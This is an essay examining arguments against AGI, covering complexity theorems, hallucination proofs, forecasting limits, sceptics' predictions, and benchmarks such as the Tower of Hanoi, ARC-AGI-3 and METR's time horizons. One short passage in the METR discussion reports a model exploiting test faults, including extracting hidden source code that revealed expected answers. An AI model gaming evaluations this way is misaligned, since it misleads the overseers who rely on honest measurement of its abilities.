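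In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from the existence of people. If no physical process could produce language users in a feasible time, then our appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the problems that computer scientists regard as intractable have fast solutions. He would sooner doubt the computer scientists' assumption than believe in the accident. This is some evidence that making minds is not intractable in general, but it is only weak evidence about whether companies can make them, since evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and didn't work by imitating recordings of human behaviour.

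### A correct theorem and a false forecast

Researchers have proved limits on what a transformer can compute. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work for each token it produces, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

Suppose somebody lists 10,000 swaps of five numbered cups and asks for the final order. A person would update the order after each swap, which takes 10,000 steps, one after another. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do that. It could instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 14 rounds. But a longer list needs more rounds, so with any fixed number of layers, this method fails on a long enough list. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, though few specialists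 expect one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise the earlier results. A transformer that answers straight after reading can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle. On the usual assumption that certain larger classes really are larger, there are problems it cannot solve at every input length. It cannot imitate every finite-state machine (a device that updates its state with each symbol it reads, as in the cup problem) or always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Training cannot remove this limit, because it holds even for ideal parameters. A critic who cites these results therefore isn't committing the redescription fallacy, because a theorem connects the description to the failure.

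Now let the model write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new line requires only one small update, which a few layers can manage, and the model can read the previous line back as a kind of memory. Researchers call such intermediate writing a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it adds, depending on how many steps the model may write for an input of length $n$:

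| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way streets |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state machine, so also the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual definition of "tractable". Behind the lower rows is the result

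$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

If a Turing machine can decide a problem in about $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can decide it by writing about $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this by designing a transformer that imitates the machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step, including the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to work out which square the machine is on, finds the machine's last visit to that square, and retrieves the symbol written then. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises later results showing that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

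The earlier theorems are still correct, but they do not show that language models can never manage long sequential reasoning. Someone who read only the theorems in 2023 might well have forecast this, and tests seemed to confirm it, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems modelled on the theorems. The forecast was wrong because it also assumed that a model must answer at once. Researchers had been letting models write intermediate steps since 2021, and AI companies have since trained transformers to reason at length before answering.

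Enthusiasts can misuse the new result in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. They also let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text, although *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues in which a chain of thought makes inherently serial problems solvable with finite precision. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice. Errors also accumulate, so a model that tracks each swap correctly 99.99% of the time still loses track of the cups in about 63% of attempts at 10,000 swaps. Only tests can show how reliably real models follow long procedures, and researchers at Apple tried to measure this with a set of puzzles in 2025.

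### Hallucination and the right to say "I don't know"

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state falsehoods. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination. Critics could take this to mean that language models will never be reliable.

In the paper's formal world, every question has one right answer, given by a computable function $f$, and a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that answer. The proof is a diagonal argument. We can list all the models that a training procedure could produce and assign a different question to each. We then define $f$ so that the right answer to each question differs from the answer given by its assigned model, which makes every model wrong on at least one question.

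The argument is valid, but it applies to any computer program, and to people too if thinking is computable, so it has almost nothing to do with language models in particular. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem as a reason to give models outside help, such as documents to consult. That is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. A model with a database attached is still a program, so somebody can construct an $f$ on which the combined system fails.

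Xu and colleagues choose the truth after seeing the models, whereas in ordinary life the facts come first. If a computable function gives all those facts, as the proof assumes, then a program that computes that function never hallucinates. Errors on infinitely many questions may also be harmless, because there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long and nobody asks them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of meeting such an error can become negligible.

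In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more useful account of why models make things up. They asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They show that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. But a system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. For example, a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a stored list and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

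Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' hallucination to how people score them. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If the test deducted a tenth of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose almost a tenth of a point on average, and abstaining would score better.

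The two groups disagree less than their titles imply, because they define "hallucination" differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from $f$. *Innovation* (2026) describes an even odder definition, from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new discovery. A model that always abstains is useless, and people have to measure how many questions a model can answer at an acceptable error rate.

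### Complex systems and the weather

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human mind, and that this is impossible. Computers can run only mathematical models, they argue, and no one can write a model that accurately predicts a complex system like the brain, whose parts keep changing how they interact and which never settles into a stable statistical pattern. They think learning from data doesn't help, because a sample of the system's past behaviour doesn't represent its future behaviour.

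Landgrebe and Smith are largely right about prediction, but their argument is weak where it claims that a machine must emulate the mind. A good weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but it produces realistic storms about as often as real ones occur. Similarly, a machine in a conversation needs to give a sensible reply, not the exact reply a particular person would have given. They could answer that sensible replies depend on circumstances that keep changing, so a machine trained on the past will eventually fail. It may, but that is a prediction about how well learning carries over to new situations, and people can test it.

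The weather also supplies a limit that does hold. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose they double every 1.5 days. If the initial error is $e_0$ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = 1.5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right) \text{ days}$$

Making measurements a thousand times better divides $e_0$ by 1,000, which adds 15 days because $\log_2 1000$ is about 10. Making them a million times better adds 30 days. Adding a year would require measurements about $10^{73}$ times better, which no conceivable set of instruments could supply.

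The formula assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere and unlimited computing power, so the forecaster's intelligence doesn't appear in it. Real forecasters have neither, so a more intelligent forecaster could still make better predictions than they do, up to the limit. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors probably grow faster than larger ones, which would make the gain from better instruments even smaller.

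A meteorologist can confidently dismiss the claim that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, will tell a farmer whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, and her doing so isn't a failure of imagination. The same goes for the claim that a superintelligence could read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, from the encrypted text alone. Every message of that length fits the text equally well, so no amount of intelligence can work out from the text which one was sent. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many other limits, from undecidable problems to physical limits on inference.

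These dismissals are narrow, however. The meteorologist has no grounds to deny that a machine could forecast next year's average rainfall. Chaos also doesn't rule out controlling a system, because someone who can keep measuring and correcting it doesn't need a long forecast. And a superintelligence might read the encrypted message by stealing the key.

Physics limits computers as well. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers examines how the physical reality of computation bears on AGI. Arguments about energy, memory and chips may give good reasons to expect delay or high costs, but they can't easily show that physics forbids human-level intelligence, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

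### Testing a claim of impossibility

Three questions help to show whether a theorem really supports a dismissal.

A mathematical or physical limit counts against AGI only if it applies to machines but not to people. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem either, so it gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people. A limit that applies to both can still refute a particular claim that machines will far surpass us, such as the claim that a superintelligence will predict next year's weather.

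A mathematical limit may apply only to the worst cases of a problem, not to typical ones. Finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, but delivery firms plan good routes every day because they can accept one slightly longer than the best. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfying a long list of logical conditions, which is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables. Anyone who argues from the worst case has to show that the real task is one of the hard ones. This is easy to show for breaking a one-time pad, because every case is equally impossible.

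*Does the limit apply to the whole system, including its tools?* A limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass is weak evidence about what it can do when it can write notes and run programs. People are also much worse at long division without paper. Better instruments are tools too, but the weather formula already accounts for them.

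## Failures of current AI systems as evidence about future ones

Most people who dismiss AI point to something an AI system got wrong, such as a miscounted letter or an invented court case, and conclude that systems of this kind will never get it right. The failures are usually real, but the inference from "today's systems fail at X" to "this approach cannot do X" is weak.

A single failure by a current system is poor evidence about future ones, because sceptics and their opponents both expected it. Suppose it seems equally likely that the present approach will never do a given task and that it will do it within the next ten years. Today's system is certain to fail in the first case and has perhaps a 90% chance of failing in the second. Seeing it fail should therefore raise the probability of "never" from 50% to only about 53%.

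For a failure to be better evidence about future systems, the critic has to show that the system lacked the ability, rather than that someone prompted it badly or graded its answer wrongly. A known mechanism should explain the failure, and there should be some reason to think that the mechanism will persist despite more training, longer reasoning and tools.

For years chatbots tended to say that "strawberry" contains two r's. They made this mistake because a model receives text as tokens, which split "strawberry" into two or three chunks rather than individual letters. A model that first writes the letters out one at a time, or runs a line of code, avoids the problem, so the failure was no basis for saying that AI would never count letters correctly.

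### What informed sceptics argue

The best-known sceptics are familiar with the science. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, and François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and badly on other cases. Recently he has put more emphasis on reliability. When a chart of AI progress alarmed many people online in May 2026, he replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covered only software and counted a model as able to do a task if the model succeeded half the time, which he called "a low bar". He also thinks much of the recent progress came from attaching conventional programs, such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, to the models rather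 than from making the models bigger.

LeCun has two main arguments. One is that text contains too little information about the physical world for a model to learn how that world works. The other is about errors. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, then

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ tokens}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the chance of an error at each token, $e$, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is free of errors 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. A sound inference from current failures to future ones needs a mechanism like this. The argument assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the answer and that the model cannot notice a mistake and go back to correct it. People can test both assumptions.

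Chollet separates skill from the ability to acquire it. A system with enough training data can become very good at chess without being any good at learning a new game. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded that runs tests of learning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as *efficiently* as a human can". On this view, a long list of things AI does well is weak evidence for AGI, because developers may have trained it for each one.

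The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because firms, laws and habits change slowly. People often mistake this view about adoption for a dismissal of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating a test score as a measure of usefulness, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

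### The Tower of Hanoi

For a few months in 2025, the favourite evidence for a permanent limit on AI was how models performed on a child's puzzle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise a step at a time. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

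In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The player has to move all the other discs to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ discs. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255, and fifteen need 32,767.

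Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and with a few more discs they never succeeded. Near the collapse they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

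Critics soon found faults in the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, in its corrected form, estimates that each move takes ten tokens to write. At that rate the fifteen-disc solution takes about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, so even a model that could work out every move correctly would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues later removed every case with more than twelve discs, but twelve may still be too many. The prompt required complete lists of moves in the thinking as well as in the answer, and writing 4,095 moves twice takes about 82,000 tokens, which also exceeds the limit.

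The river-crossing puzzle had a worse fault. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of its starting positions had no solution. In the puzzle, a boat has to carry actors and their agents across a river, and no actor may be left with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat with three places for the larger groups, but groups of six or more pairs need one with four. They now count only the groups with fewer than six pairs.

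These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but the collapse began at much smaller sizes. An eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. They failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes eleven moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also considers a model that rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. The number of tokens needed would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and the model would reach its token limit at seven discs, very close to where the collapse began. But a model that had run out of room would have used up its tokens, and the models tested mostly stopped well before that.

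So the models did lack an ability, at least when working unaided, but the reason is much less clear. LeCun's formula doesn't fit the results well. A first error around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate the models would have solved the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Claude also made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten discs, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from one model's choice of tokens, its accuracy still collapsed. They present these results as open questions and suggest that models may do worse on puzzles that appear less often on the web.

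Without a mechanism, there was no way to tell whether the failure would outlast the models of 2025. Tools also make the failure harder to interpret, because a program that prints the solution for any number of discs takes about five lines. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, which is reasonable for studying unaided reasoning. But they also asked how anyone could expect a model that can't follow such steps on its own to write complex code. Later models did write complex code, and a month after the paper appeared, experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Failing at a long, repetitive puzzle turned out to be a poor guide to what else this kind of system could do.

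### ARC-AGI and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning, so success on them should be harder to attribute to practice. In the original 2019 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did very badly on it for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and ARC Prize released a harder second version a few months later. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

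ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and even the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The percentages need some care, because they are not the share of games completed. The score for each level is

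$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1, with later levels counting for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would also score below 100%. A model that finished every level, but took ten times as many actions as that player, would score 1%. The formula counts only actions in the game. Any amount of calculation between moves is free.

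Scores then rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that extrapolating this trend would suggest models will master the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

OpenAI then objected to the way ARC Prize had run the test. A model plays these games through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled to 38.3% when the company turned on two features of its ordinary service, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material when the record gets long. This implies that OpenAI's own runs without the two features scored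 about 13%, not the official 7.8%. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly. He had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. With one that researchers had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't, so most of the intelligence in that case came from the researchers.

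When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, by how much reasoning the tester allowed:

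| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different rows, but the gap within each row is at least about 36 points, and at medium effort it is about 60. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did nearly as well at medium effort as at maximum. With only its notes, it needed as much reasoning as possible, presumably because it kept having to work things out again.

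The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but 99.9% is closer to a measure of capability, meaning what a system can do when used well, because customers can leave the memory switched on. The low scores in March were probably due in part to the harness rather than to a limit of language models, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without any change to the model.

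The result is harder to interpret in terms of Chollet's distinction. In either the Provider Adapter or the Standard runs, a model that only recalled its training should not do well at unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize says Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But companies knew the format by then and could have trained models on thousands of similar games. There is some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

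Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that ARC Prize has said Astra's score is not proof of AGI because the games are closed and follow fixed rules. That seems right, and ARC Prize isn't changing its standard, since Chollet has long said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But the same reasoning also weakens the sceptics' case, because if a score of 99.9% on such games proves little about the rest of the world, so did a score of 0.37%.

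### Half the time

The chart that Marcus was replying to comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate by task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

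Marcus complained that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. The curve gives a rough idea. METR's method amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^b}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $T$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the first version of the task suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values give a $b$ of about 0.8. The same curve then puts GPT-5's horizon at about 4 minutes for 95% success and about 30 seconds for 99%. These last two are extrapolations, and real results might be better or worse.

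Marcus is therefore right that the headline figure, a 2-hour horizon, makes the models look more capable than they are. On GPT-5's curve, the horizon is only half a minute for work where one failure in a hundred is too many, so the model could not be relied on to take over an afternoon of such work.

However, his point supports a delay better than a limit. Even Witkin, one of the chart's harshest critics, notes in *Against the METR graph* that models have improved at a similar rate by the 80% measure. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% figure in about ten months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in a little under three years. Anyone who thinks reliability is a permanent obstacle has to explain why the longer horizons should stop growing.

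The curve is also evidence against the simplest form of LeCun's argument. If models failed only because they made errors at a constant rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but it was less than a fifth. So GPT-5 failed at a fair number of short tasks and succeeded at a fair number of long ones, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the kind of task.

### What the task suite leaves out

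METR's measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. METR estimated that length at 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR (2026) reported in its notes on the revised suite that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the rest would take them.

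Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon then depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Enthusiasts have to meet the same condition as sceptics here: a success has to come from ability, too. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before it could appear.)

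Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A computer can mark every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require the model to save a scarce resource, and mistakes are penalised in few of them. He also thinks the group whose times set the human baseline was too small and unrepresentative. Office work often involves what the suite leaves out. Lee points out that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

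METR has since tried to measure some of this with a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and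 was not surprised by the result.

Current systems' weakness at tasks where success is hard to judge is probably the best evidence the sceptics have at present, because there is a plausible explanation for it. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a direction for research. More training of the same kind would not obviously help, since it would still lack a way to tell good work from bad.

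But nobody has shown that the mechanism is permanent. Human raters can score judgement, though slowly and at some cost, and skill learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others. The figures that companies have begun to publish about their own work partly show how much carries over.

### Real work inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that work through a task on their own) complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

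These figures are much lower than METR's. A model that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks in METR's suite should succeed at nearly every three-hour task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as proof that benchmarks mislead people about current capabilities, and says the gap is growing, especially at 80% success.

OpenAI's four figures allow a rough check. If we take three and six hours as the typical task lengths and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon on real work grew from just under an hour in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubled roughly every five months, not far behind the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17. These estimates are crude, particularly at 80%, because OpenAI's figures include no tasks shorter than two hours. If they are even roughly right, Naam and the people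 he criticises are both describing something real, since agents can complete much longer tasks than before but are still unreliable on short ones.

The pattern recurs in other tests of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and said it answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, the model would answer 91% correctly on a single attempt. An analyst who got one answer in eleven wrong, without knowing which, would need somebody to check every answer.

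### Claims with dates

LeCun made one of the clearest predictions in an interview in January 2022. He said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained purely on text would never learn it. Within about a year, models trained on text were answering questions about this correctly. The text must have contained the information, spread across millions of sentences about tables, trays and spilled drinks. He was wrong because he treated his inability to think of a source as proof that none existed. Answering questions about tables doesn't test his broader view that a machine needs more than text to act competently in the physical world.

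Marcus's best-known essay, from March 2022, was titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and nothing in METR's series since then looks like a wall. Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning progress from size alone. Later evidence gives that narrower claim some support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal work and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research.

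So Marcus may have been right that bigger models would not be enough, and readers who took him to mean that progress would stop were badly misled. The narrower claim is also much less useful for predicting when AGI might arrive, because if "this approach" excludes reinforcement learning, code interpreters and everything else developers have added since 2020, hardly anyone still follows it.

Marcus did better in May 2025, when some enthusiasts were saying that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, said that this didn't pass even the most basic sniff test. A year later METR's horizon for software had passed 12 hours, but the prediction was about messy tasks in general. OpenAI's agents, working for the company that built them, completed 23% of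 two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and still less than half in October. On that evidence, Marcus and Davis were right to reject the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades, so nobody can judge it yet. GPT-4 did well on a bar exam in 2023, but firms still employ lawyers to do most of what lawyers did then. Even inside OpenAI, adoption has been uneven. In October 2026, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. They have the same models available, but some have changed how they work far more than others. But the median also rose by 62% in a single month, which is fast.

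In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet about 2029. He listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. He said he would concede if AI managed three of them. Musk didn't take the bet, but the prediction is specific enough to test, and about three years remain before the deadline.

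## Past dismissals and past promises by experts

Older predictions about technology are useful because we now know how they turned out. People who expect AGI often cite the astronomer who argued that aeroplanes couldn't fly, while people who doubt it cite the self-driving cars that companies promised for 2020. But knowing that a prediction was wrong helps very little unless we also know what evidence it was based on and which step of the reasoning failed.

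### Newcomb and the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was one of the most respected scientists in the United States. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, he imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that a watchmaker would build it and it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

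The arithmetic is right, but a wing's lift also depends on its speed. A machine of weight $W$ and wing area $S$ stays up if it flies at

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_L}}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and angle. Doubling the size doubles $W/S$, so the larger machine has to fly about 41% faster. That takes about eleven times the power for eight times the weight, so any one design does become too heavy for its engine at some size. Newcomb never calculated that size. He also assumed that the design stayed the same, a condition that a newspaper summary of a later article, *The Prospects for Flying*, spells out. Engineers who want a bigger machine usually change the design.

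He did know that speed mattered. In October 1903 he raised a new objection based on it, asking how an aviator held up only by speed could ever slow down and land (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024).

Other people had already dealt with both points. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered machine weighing about 25 pounds for roughly a kilometre. Library of America (2013) reprints his announcement that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable, which appeared four years before Newcomb's article in the same magazine. Glider pilots had been landing for years by raising the nose and losing speed just above the ground. The engineer and gliding pioneer Octave Chanute advised inventors in *Chanute Experiments* to test full-sized machines with a rider, because models seldom flew the same way twice and had nobody aboard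 to report what had gone wrong. Newcomb, by contrast, wanted to start with the insect and see whether something a little larger was possible.

The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after Newcomb's question about landing appeared. He had pictured the wing as a stiff metal sheet twenty metres square, but the Wrights stretched cloth over a braced wooden frame with about an eighth of that area. According to Clarke, Newcomb then conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but said they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's claim to have demonstrated that long flights were impossible.

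Clarke classes Newcomb's dismissal of flying machines as a failure of nerve because the facts were in print, though he also says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics. To his credit, Newcomb said what would change his mind, which was a new metal, a new force or control over gravity. But he left out the exception that mattered, a better design made of ordinary materials.

### Rutherford's moonshine

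In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Experiments in his own laboratory supported him. Two physicists there, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). At one million electronvolts per proton, they would have put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

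How much Rutherford ruled out depends on which report of his speech is accurate. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he made a true claim limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In the Times report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the process a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he said that we were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, which proved false within about twenty years.

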